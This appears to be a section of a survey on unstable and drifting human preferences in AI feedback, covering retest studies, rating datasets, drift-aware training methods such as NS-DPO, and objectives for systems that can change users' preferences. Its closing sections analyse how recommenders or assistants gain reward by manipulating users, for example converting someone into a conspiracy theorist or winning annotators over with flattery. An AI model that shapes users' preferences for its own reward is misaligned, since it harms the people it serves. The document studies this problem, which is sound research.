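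A more practical check is to train on early answers and test on later ones. Keswani and colleagues did this with their kidney survey. They first identified 153 people whose repeated answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. In three of four tests, a model's error rate for this group rose significantly with the number of questions since training. The rise was smaller for everyone else.

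Neither check explains why people changed. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. They think engineers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

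### Answers without a settled view

Psychologists and political scientists have studied unstable answers for decades. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many changed their answers. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on some issues and chose an answer more or less at random. Such answers became known as *non-attitudes*.

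The timing of the changes supports this explanation. If people's opinions drift, their answers should match their original ones less well after four years than after two. If some people hold firm views and everyone else guesses, the answers should match equally well after either interval. Converse found almost no difference between the two intervals on the question of whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power.

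If 20% of respondents have a firm view on a two-option question and the other 80% guess, 60% of answers will match on a retest, however long the gap. The match rate would be about the same if every respondent chose one option with a fixed probability of 72%, so a single retest can't distinguish the two populations. Asking the question ten times can, because about 20% of the mixed population would give the same answer every time, compared with 4% of the uniform one.

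Political scientists still disagree about how much of this instability comes from the people answering and how much from vague questions. If vague questions were the cause, well-informed people's answers should change about as much as everyone else's, and tests of that prediction have had mixed results.

People may also construct a preference while they answer. The classic evidence is the *preference reversal*, which psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described in 1971. People may choose one option over another but assign a higher value to the one they rejected. For example, they tend to choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize but put a higher price on one with a small chance of a large prize.

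Someone could reverse her preference in this way every week for years, so a reversal can occur even when preferences are stationary. If a company moves from ratings to comparisons halfway through a project, the resulting reversals can be mistaken for drift. The survey of human feedback cites research in which preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagreed significantly.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, describes people forming their preferences as they spoke. Four participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, but then got stuck on working hours when comparing two patients and began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. A retest would record this change as an inconsistency,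 although the later answer was arguably more considered.

### Inconsistent ratings in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets used to study human feedback. People rated chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on a scale of about 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

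Both percentages depend heavily on the choice of pairs. In a robustness check on PRISM that used the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of pairs, the rate was 54.9%. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people, and four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one pair matches a prompt about how a school records grades with one about pupils' personal details. By the researchers' own coding, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

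The three pairs with equivalent content are better evidence. Ratings within these pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

From PRISM, the researchers also selected and classified 44 inconsistent cases, in which one person had rated exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart:

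| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer to whether one can bury a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

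The classification depended partly on the content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, largely because the researchers couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them.

To test whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues returned to PluriHarms and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. When they removed the people who varied most by this measure, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The people who remained rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than those removed.

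This measure doesn't use repeated questions. It also counts someone as inconsistent if they judge each prompt by its details rather than its theme. In a simulation with panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11, so part of the effect may come from using different people. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

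Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the annotators' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and that they varied with the wording and type of content. The researchers do suspect inattention in the four artefact cases, and someone who rates "Hello" at both 10 and 100 may have been bored.

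Another objection is that the inconsistencies are ordinary noise, which a better statistical model could account for, for instance by giving each annotator a separate error rate. The researchers answer that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. An engineer should discard an answer that reflects no preference, but should ask a better question if the answer depended on the wording. They also say that less consistent annotators were systematically more lenient, whereas ordinary noise would cancel out. The argument about remedies is convincing, but the one about leniency is weaker because it relies on the variation within themes.

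All of these figures come from ratings, so they can't be read as error rates for the pairwise choices that most of the methods in earlier sections learn from. A person who rates two replies 60 and 40 on Monday and 85 and 65 on Friday is inconsistent by the 15-point rule but prefers the same reply on both days. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast on Chatbot Arena, where people rejected both answers more often over time while their choices between answers showed no trend.

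### Standards that shift as an agent improves

People who rate an agent while it learns may become stricter as it improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied 50 people who each watched an agent learn three video games, for five to ten minutes per game, and continuously rated its behaviour from −1 to 1. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward any exploration at first but later expect the agent to pursue its goal, so the same behaviour can get a high rating early on and a low one later.

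The researchers used an image-recognition network to group similar moments of play and found that these often received very different ratings. The pattern was clear in a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek but weaker in bowling. This is good evidence of inconsistency but not of a trend over time, because random error would also give similar moments different ratings. A stronger test would check whether ratings of similar moments differ more when the moments are further apart in time.

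Their remedy is to compare ratings only when they are close together. Suppose the rating at time $t$ is $f_t = r_t + c_t$, where $r_t$ is the quality of the behaviour and $c_t$ is how generous the person feels. For two nearby moments,

$$f_t - f_s = (r_t - r_s) + (c_t - c_s) \approx r_t - r_s,$$

because her generosity hardly changes in a few seconds. Pref-GUIDE takes windows of ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turns each window into 45 pairwise comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A Bradley–Terry model then learns a reward function for each person, and the agent continues training on it after the person has left.

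With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this worked better than predicting the raw ratings in all three games, but with all 50 people it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then added a voting stage, in which the reward functions of all 50 people compare each pair of clips and the average result becomes the label. The voting version did best in every game, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a reward function that experts had designed. Removing the short windows made the results noticeably worse, which is indirect evidence that standards shifted.

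The method corrects for changes in strictness but not for changes in ranking. If a person prefers exploration to a direct route in the first minute and the reverse in the ninth, her early and late comparisons contradict each other, and the reward function again averages them. Short windows would make no difference for the writing assistant, because the user already compares two drafts at the same moment and her ranking still changes.

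### Where stability is a fair approximation

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the usual assumption reasonable when people understand the question in the same way, already have a lasting view, and can express it without the format distorting it. They expect many comparisons where one option is clearly better to meet these conditions.

The best evidence on whether recorded preferences are stable comes from Boerstler and colleagues. In their larger study, 52 people judged the same six pairs of kidney patients twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In three of the pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, for example one who would gain 20 years of life instead of 5 and had also waited longer. Participants gave their usual answer to these pairs at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs were controversial, and participants gave their usual answer to them 86–88% of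 the time.

Haste doesn't explain the difference, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when the choice was close, meaning that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their answers gave the two patients similar scores.

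The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests the same thing. People who had called one answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers decided to test their models only on the stronger preferences.

Answers to clear questions are stable partly because a change in taste barely affects them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a draft with a 4-point lead wins 98% of the time, and 95% of the time if the user's taste shifts one point against it. The same shift reverses a half-point lead, lowering the win rate from 62% to 38%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, an engineer would need about 570 answers from each period for the clear pair, but only about 60 for the close one. High agreement on clear pairs is a good reason to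 trust those labels, but close pairs are more useful to repeat when testing for drift.

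## Updating a model when preferences drift

An engineer who has good evidence that a user's preferences have changed must decide what to do with the user's old answers. Those answers describe preferences the user no longer has, but they may be most of the data. The remedies in this section all try to serve the user's latest preferences, and the next section covers whether those preferences deserve priority.

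### Five ways to treat old answers

| Option | What it assumes about the change | What it costs in data |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all answers | There is none, or it is too small to matter | Nothing, but new answers have to outvote the old ones |
| Use a recent window | Preferences hold steady for at least the length of the window | Every answer older than the window |
| Discount by age | Preferences change at a roughly known pace, at unknown times | Part of every older answer |
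| Detect a change and restart | Changes are rare, sudden and large | Every answer before the restart, plus the delay in noticing |
| Ask again | None, if the person can and will answer | New answers, and so her time |

A data window that starts before the preferences changed mixes old preferences with new ones, and a window that is too short leaves out useful data. Ji and Chen's method, which uses five-second windows, avoids part of this problem by pooling the comparisons from every window instead of discarding the older ones. However, it corrects only for changes in how strictly people judge, not in how they rank the options.

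Restarting works well in the running example because the change is large. Suppose the assistant restarts, keeping only the latest ten answers, whenever the longer draft won three or fewer of them. While the user prefers longer drafts with probability 0.8, any given ten answers have about a 0.09% chance of triggering a restart. Ten answers after that probability falls to 0.2, the chance is 88%. If the probability had fallen only to 0.6, the chance would be 5%, and the assistant would probably keep using outdated answers for a long time.

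The assistant can avoid guessing when the user's preferences changed by showing her some of her old comparisons again and giving the new answers full weight. Ten answers are enough to tell which length she now prefers, but the estimated probability that she chooses it still has a margin of error of about 0.25.

### Discounting the running example

Discounting multiplies the weight of an answer by a factor $\gamma$ for every newer answer. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the latest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and the oldest of the 100 about 0.006. The exact result depends on the order of the answers within each period, so this calculation gives every answer its period's share, 0.8 or 0.2. The latest 40 answers have a total weight of 17.43 and the first 60 have 2.45, so the estimated probability that she prefers the longer draft is

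$$\frac{17.43\times0.2 + 2.45\times0.8}{17.43+2.45} \approx 0.27.$$

The unweighted estimate was 0.56, and the current value is 0.20. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference moves from +0.24 to −0.97, so the assistant now correctly infers that she prefers short drafts.

The price is a noisier estimate. The number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 38.5,$$

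where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. The next table compares several choices. Its last column combines the error from outdated answers with the error from chance.

| Method | Estimated probability | Equivalent number of answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 0.56 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Latest 60 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.21 |
| Latest 40 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.06 |
| Latest 20 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.09 |
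| Discount, γ = 0.99 | 0.49 | 92 | 0.29 |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 0.27 | 38.5 | 0.10 |
| Discount, γ = 0.90 | 0.21 | 19 | 0.09 |
| Discount, γ = 0.80 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.13 |

The window of 40 does best, but only because it happens to start exactly at the change, and the engineer can't know when that is. The exact setting matters less with discounting. Factors of 0.95 and 0.90 do about equally well, although old answers affect the first more and chance affects the second more.

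If the user's taste had never changed, a factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ would have raised the typical error from 0.04 to 0.064 for no benefit. More data wouldn't fix this, because the equivalent number of answers can't exceed $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = 39$, even after 10,000 comparisons.

### Non-stationary DPO

Son and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Their method, NS-DPO, starts from a Bradley–Terry model with dates, in which the reward function $r$ can differ from one time step $t$ to the next:

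$$P(A \succ B \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t)\big).$$

The method doesn't try to reconstruct the reward function at every past date. It estimates only the current one, at time $T$, and gives old comparisons less weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(\text{winner}_i)-\hat r_\theta(\text{loser}_i)\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of comparison $i$, and $\hat r_\theta$ is the reward implicit in the policy, as in ordinary DPO. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and the weights add practically no computation to training.

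The theory covers a simplified policy with $d$ parameters. Let $\theta^*_t$ be the best parameters for the preferences at time $t$. These may change at any time and in any direction, as long as the total change stays within a known budget $B_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\|\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\big\| \le B_T.$$

The proof sets $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so a larger budget means faster forgetting. With $n$ comparisons, the expected shortfall in reward is then at most of order

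$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

up to logarithms. Standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$ when preferences are fixed. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data under drift, compared with four times as much without it.

The bound shrinks only if the total drift $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. If a population's preferences keep changing at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The guarantee is therefore useful for preferences that change a limited amount and then settle. It also requires some comparisons from every time step, because the method assumes nothing about how preferences change. An engineer has to know $B_T$ to set $\gamma$ as in the proof.

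### How well it worked, and on what

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with eight parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for the first third, rotated gradually during the second, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of test comparisons correctly for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. The formula from the proof would give a $\gamma$ of about 0.94. A sliding window ended up just as accurate if it covered the last 33 steps, when preferences were stable, but it needed more training steps and was more sensitive to the window's length.

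The other tests used Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one, the preferred answers to survey questions on global issues drifted from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, which could in principle let the model learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

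In another test, one automatic scoring model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. NS-DPO's lead grew as the change came later and affected more labels, reaching up to 20%. When up to 70% of the labels changed, the two methods did about equally well. NS-DPO does better after a late change because it gives recent comparisons more weight. If the change comes at step 81 of 100, outdated comparisons outnumber current ones four to one, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ the current ones carry about 65% of the total weight.

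NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO on data without any drift. The training set had 10,000 comparisons, and a discount factor of 0.95 leaves the equivalent of about 3,900. That was apparently enough for the task, but a single user who has given 100 answers has far less data to spare.

In a third test, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from when the switch happened. Their formula gives 0.91 for a switch at step 50 and 0.77 for one at step 80. An engineer who knew when the switch happened could discard all earlier data, so this test is less informative about practice than the two with a fixed $\gamma$.

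All of this drift was simulated. In two of the tests, the researchers assigned dates to the comparisons at random, and the survey test is more like a change in who answers than a change in anyone's mind. A stronger test would use comparisons that the same people made on known dates. Keswani and colleagues have such data from their kidney survey, but they didn't test whether discounting would improve their models' predictions.

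Their results suggest that discounting would not help everyone. For 55 of the 404 participants, answers to repeated questions were less stable than the median, but the models fitted to each session were more stable than the median. These people seemed to apply much the same rule throughout, with a lot of random error, so discounting would throw away their data without tracking any change.

### Forgetting only what has changed

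Windows, discounts and restarts forget everything at the same rate. But a user who starts to prefer shorter replies probably still wants them to be polite and accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting only the part of a model that has started to make mistakes.

One system chooses among replies that several language models have written to the same prompt. A small neural network predicts how the user will rate each reply, and the system tracks its uncertainty about different features of a reply, which might correspond to length or formality. In the standard version of this approach, uncertainty only shrinks as ratings accumulate. Its uncertainty can therefore stay low about a preference that the user has dropped, and it stops trying the replies whose ratings would correct the mistake.

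PEARL adds a way for uncertainty to increase again. After each rating, it compares the prediction error with the recent average error for that user. If the error is larger, it raises the uncertainty about the features of that reply in proportion to the square of the error, but never above the starting level. The system then tries more replies that differ in those features. If a user's preference changes for one of ten features, PEARL should have to relearn only that one, whereas uniform forgetting makes the system relearn all ten.

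The researchers tested PEARL on the PRISM ratings, which cover 1,500 people and 21 language models, and simulated drift by flipping some users' preferences. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 3 to 10 points higher than the windowing and discounting methods, and 4 points higher than always choosing the reply with the best predicted rating. Without drift, it did about as well as that simpler rule. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing at random.

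PEARL reacts to prediction errors whatever their cause, and its running average gives the latest error a weight of 0.7. Suppose predictions for a user are normally off by 0.05, and one careless rating is off by 0.5. The average jumps to 0.365 and takes two more ratings to fall back below 0.1. In the meantime, the system experiments more with what it shows her. The mechanism that raises uncertainty was active in about 40% of interactions, so it works more as a constant adjustment than as a way to detect rare changes.

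### An agent that learns from its mistakes

An assistant that serves one person can also rely on her to object when it makes a mistake. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* analyses how much this helps. Its agent, PAHF, keeps written notes about each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't resolve the ambiguity, PAHF asks a question before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it revises the notes.

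Suppose a user's preferences switch a few times over $T$ rounds, but the requests are always clear to the agent, so it never asks about them. The paper proves that without feedback after acting, the agent's expected number of errors grows in proportion to $T$. The proof uses two actions and one switch at a random time. Nothing the agent observes depends on when the switch happens, so in round $t$ the old action is wrong with probability $t/T$ and the new one with probability $1-t/T$. Even if the agent always picks the action less likely to be wrong, it makes about $T/4$ errors on average, or 250 in 1,000 rounds.

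With feedback, the agent makes at most one error per switch, because the first correction tells it what to do until the next switch. In the example, this reduces 250 errors to one. If a share $a$ of requests is ambiguous and the agent asks up to $k$ questions about each, with $m$ possible answers per question, the expected number of errors is of order

$$C + aTm^{-k},$$

where $C$ is the number of switches.

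This is much better than the guarantees for duels, where regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but it requires much better feedback. The user has to correct every error truthfully, and each correction has to reveal the right action. The comparison also depends on a rule that the agent asks only when it notices an ambiguity. An agent that checked its notes with the user every 20 rounds would ask 50 questions over 1,000 rounds and make at most 19 errors after a switch, even without corrections.

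The experiments tested a simulated household and office robot with 40 users and an online shopping agent with 20. The users were computer programs, mostly language models playing a character. The agents learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and took a second test. The table gives the success rates.

| Feedback | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
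|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The robot results fit the theory well. The agent that only asked questions became confident in its notes, stopped asking, and ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. In the shopping task, every agent with a memory did better after the change than before it, perhaps because it had had a second round of learning, so those figures don't isolate how much drift hurt performance.

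An outdated record of a user's preferences can still be better than none. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) study an assistant that keeps a local record of which tools a user has liked and uses a language model only to spot requests that name a particular tool. They acknowledge that drift or noisy feedback can keep the record from ever matching the user's true habits. They prove that the combination still beats the language model alone in the long run if the record's remaining error is small enough compared with the language model's.

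### Learning from scores alone

An assistant can learn from a score how well it did but, unlike with a correction, not what the user wanted. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses scores to personalise summaries of product reviews. The system finds ten topics in the reviews, gives each user a weight for each one, and selects sentences on the topics with the highest weights. A language model turns these sentences into a summary, which the user scores between 0 and 1. The topics in that summary gain weight if the score is above the user's recent average and lose weight if it is below. Every topic keeps a small minimum weight so that it can gain weight again later.

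The average regret is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+V)\log T}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $V$ is the total change in the user's true weights over $T$ rounds. Moving all the weight from one topic to another gives $V = 2$, which triples the bound compared with fixed preferences. Roy and colleagues point out that this regret concerns only the summaries the system actually showed, and that a low value doesn't prove that it has found the user's true weights.

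One test of drift used a simulated user whose interest moved gradually from one topic to another. In both versions of the system, the estimates lagged behind the user's actual interest. The version that chose sentences partly at random recovered, but the one that always chose the best match for its current estimate recovered only weakly. It kept showing sentences on the old topic, so it got little feedback about the new one. With fixed preferences, near-deterministic selection scored 0.400 and the usual amount of randomness scored 0.398, so the randomness lowered the score very little in this simulation.

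The paper also reports a study with 61 people, who chose the personalised summary over a generic one in 69.9% of comparisons. Those summaries were tailored to a given viewing scenario, so the study didn't test whether the system can follow a real person's changing interests.

### Where the remedies fail

All of these methods can mistake noise for a change in preferences. Consider a user whose probability of preferring the longer draft stays at 0.8. An assistant that follows the majority of her last five answers will choose short drafts about 6% of the time. An agent that rewrites its notes after every correction follows only her latest answer. It will match her next choice 68% of the time, compared with 80% for always writing long drafts. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* lists mistaken and inconsistent feedback among the problems it doesn't solve. Keswani and colleagues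 suggest reweighting answers when people have changed their minds, and using training methods that tolerate noise when they haven't. To choose between these, an engineer has to know which case applies.

Forgetting can also make a model lose track of preferences that last but rarely come up. Suppose one comparison in 50 concerns letters of condolence, which the user always wants to be long. A window of the latest 40 answers may contain no such comparison. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from 50 answers ago has a weight of 0.08, and all earlier ones, spaced 50 answers apart, add less than 0.01 in total. The assistant could then write short letters of condolence because the user now prefers short emails. An engineer can reduce this risk by discounting each type of question separately, so that an answer loses weight only when newer answers of the same type arrive.

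Corrections can cause the same kind of loss. In an example from the personalised-agents paper, a user who normally drinks Coke asks for tea because she is sleepy. An agent that replaces "Coke" with "tea" in its notes treats a preference that applies only on certain occasions as a change of mind. It should add the exception and keep the original note.

Preferences that swing back and forth are also difficult because the answers an engineer discards may become relevant again. *MEMOIR* (2026), a study of recommendations based on Amazon reviews, measures how much each user's product categories, average ratings and share of new items change over time. Its method assumes that tastes keep moving in one direction, which the paper suggests may be unhelpful or even harmful for users whose tastes oscillate. A change in these measures also does not necessarily mean a change in taste, since someone who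 buys a pram and then a high chair may simply have a new need.

Finally, windows and discounts are useless if the dates are missing or wrong. If the 100 answers in the running example are shuffled, discounting them gives an estimate of about 0.56 on average, the same as weighting them equally, but with the precision of only 38.5 answers. Recording when a batch was uploaded instead of when each person answered can cause a milder version of this problem. Even correct dates can mislead if the discount depends on calendar time. At 5% a day, a user's answers lose almost 80% of their weight during a month's holiday, although nothing suggests that she has changed her mind.

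## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

The updating methods described so far are all designed to follow a user's latest preferences, and they assume that those preferences change for reasons outside the system. If the assistant itself changes what the user wants, following those preferences more closely doesn't help and can make things worse.

Suppose the user likes long replies and accepts 70% of the assistant's long drafts. Short drafts are easier to get right, so if she came to like them, she would accept 90%. Winning her over takes ten short drafts, of which she accepts only 40%. Over $N$ drafts, leaving her taste alone brings $0.7N$ acceptances, and changing it brings

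$$0.4\times10 + 0.9\,(N-10).$$

The second figure is larger once $N$ exceeds 25. An engineer who uses trial and error to maximise accepted drafts over a month rewards the assistant for changing the user's taste, even if nobody intends it. Discounting old data doesn't prevent this, and it lets the assistant benefit from the change sooner.

Dynamic regret doesn't show whether the system changed the user's preferences, because it compares the learner with the best option under each round's preferences, whatever produced them. An assistant that led the user to prefer short drafts and then wrote only short drafts would have almost no dynamic regret from then on. The statistical tests for stability would detect that her answers had changed, but not that the assistant had caused the change. To find that out, an engineer would need to compare her with similar people who hadn't used the assistant.

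### A decision process in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*,

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle,$$

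where $S$ contains the situations and $A$ the actions. The new element is $\Theta$, the set of states that the person can be in. Each state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next situation and of the person's next state, and both can depend on what the system does. The person is therefore part of the world that the system acts on.

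A state covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Someone who learns a new fact may move to a different $\theta$ even if her aims stay the same. Each state's reward function can also score actions taken while she is in another state, so a person can object today to something she would enjoy after being manipulated.

In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

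| Whose reward function | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, where Bob scores each step using the preferences he has at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores -100, because Bob still has his original preferences, and each later one scores 100. Over $H$ steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout totals $100(H-2)$, while doing nothing totals $10H$. With two steps these totals are 0 and 20, so the system does nothing. With three steps they are 100 and 30, so it shows Bob the conspiracy theories and changes his preferences.

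The mathematics gives no grounds for siding with the original Bob, although most readers will. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second story, in which Diana is lying tired on the couch and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but energised Diana is glad of it and wants more. Many people would find this influence acceptable, but the two decision processes are identical, so a formula that uses only the states and the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike.

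### Eight objectives

An engineer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The last column of the table shows what each would do to Bob over three steps if he starts with his original outlook.

| Objective | What it optimises | How it fails | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person judges it at the time | Rewards changing people into ones who give higher scores | Converts him |
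| Final reward | All steps as the person judges them at the end | Ignores every earlier objection | Converts him |
| Initial reward | All steps as the person judged them at the start | Locks in early views, and can still cause influence | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step as the person would have judged it without the system | Can't help people to develop beyond their natural course, and can still cause influence | Leaves him alone |
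| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with no effect on how the person develops | Often permits little except inaction | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, as the person judges it now | Ignores later harm, and makes the system less capable | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the engineer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still cause influence | Depends on the choice |
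| ParetoUD | Changes that no version of the person would rate below inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction | Leaves him alone |

**Real-time reward** adds up the scores a person gives in each state she passes through. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it, but it assumes that a point means the same in every state. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in her original state, and 25 and 20 in the changed state. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore gives a higher total to influencing her, even though she prefers inaction by five points in both states.

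A defender could answer that if the scores are right, converting Bob is best for him, and that if he minded enough, his original score would be far below −100, given all the steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. The paper argues that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to cancel this out, and the two versions of Bob would keep making their scores more extreme without end. This objection is fair, but it applies to any method that compares scores between versions of a person, not only to this objective.

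**Final reward** relies on hindsight, which is often better informed, but it also gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. If the system takes only one step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory leads him to score that action 100, while doing nothing leads him to score inaction 10. The system is rewarded immediately for converting Bob, without the initial penalty that protects him under real-time reward.

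**Initial reward** can still give the system an incentive to influence Bob, even though his later opinions don't count. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineer fits the reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him the theories. If he recovered, the system would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Fitting the reward function again later may not help, since a locked-in Bob would confirm that he wants more of the same. A milder case is a therapy chatbot trained on what a client wants at the start. If the client endorses an unhealthy way of thinking then, the chatbot may keep encouraging it, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

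Ignoring later preferences also doesn't prevent the system from changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, and under his original reward function it should do so and keep him a poet. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores every step −10. This change in his preferences was a side effect of giving him what he had asked for, and the assistant had no incentive to cause it.

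**ParetoUD** permits a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person expects at least as much from it as from inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other can improve on for one version without making another worse off. This can allow a good deal of influence. Someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher may agree, in every state, that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But one dissenting version is enough to block a change. Bob is safe, and Diana stays on the couch. The rule also needs a clear meaning for "inaction", which is hard to supply for a news feed that must show something.

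### Why looking less far ahead helps only sometimes

Converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so an engineer using real-time reward could prevent it by training the system to look one step ahead. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for simple cases with two states and a change that can't be reversed. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one ever could, real-time reward makes influence the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

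Other influence brings an immediate reward but does harm later. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A system that optimizes only the immediate reward will choose the headline, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon will also take the lost trust into account. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward the system for building up an addictive habit.

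A system can also optimize over a longer horizon than it appears to. Suppose a video site recommends one video at a time, choosing the one predicted to lead to the longest total viewing time for the session. The engineers then retrain the predictor on the sessions that its recommendations produced. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate and the audience is stable, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning.

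### Which objective ordinary training resembles

Carroll and colleagues say that standard training from human feedback most closely resembles optimising final reward. An annotator reads a whole reply before she judges it, so if each word counts as a step, the earlier words may already have changed her preferences. Training would then favour replies that persuade her by any means, including flattery and a confident tone.

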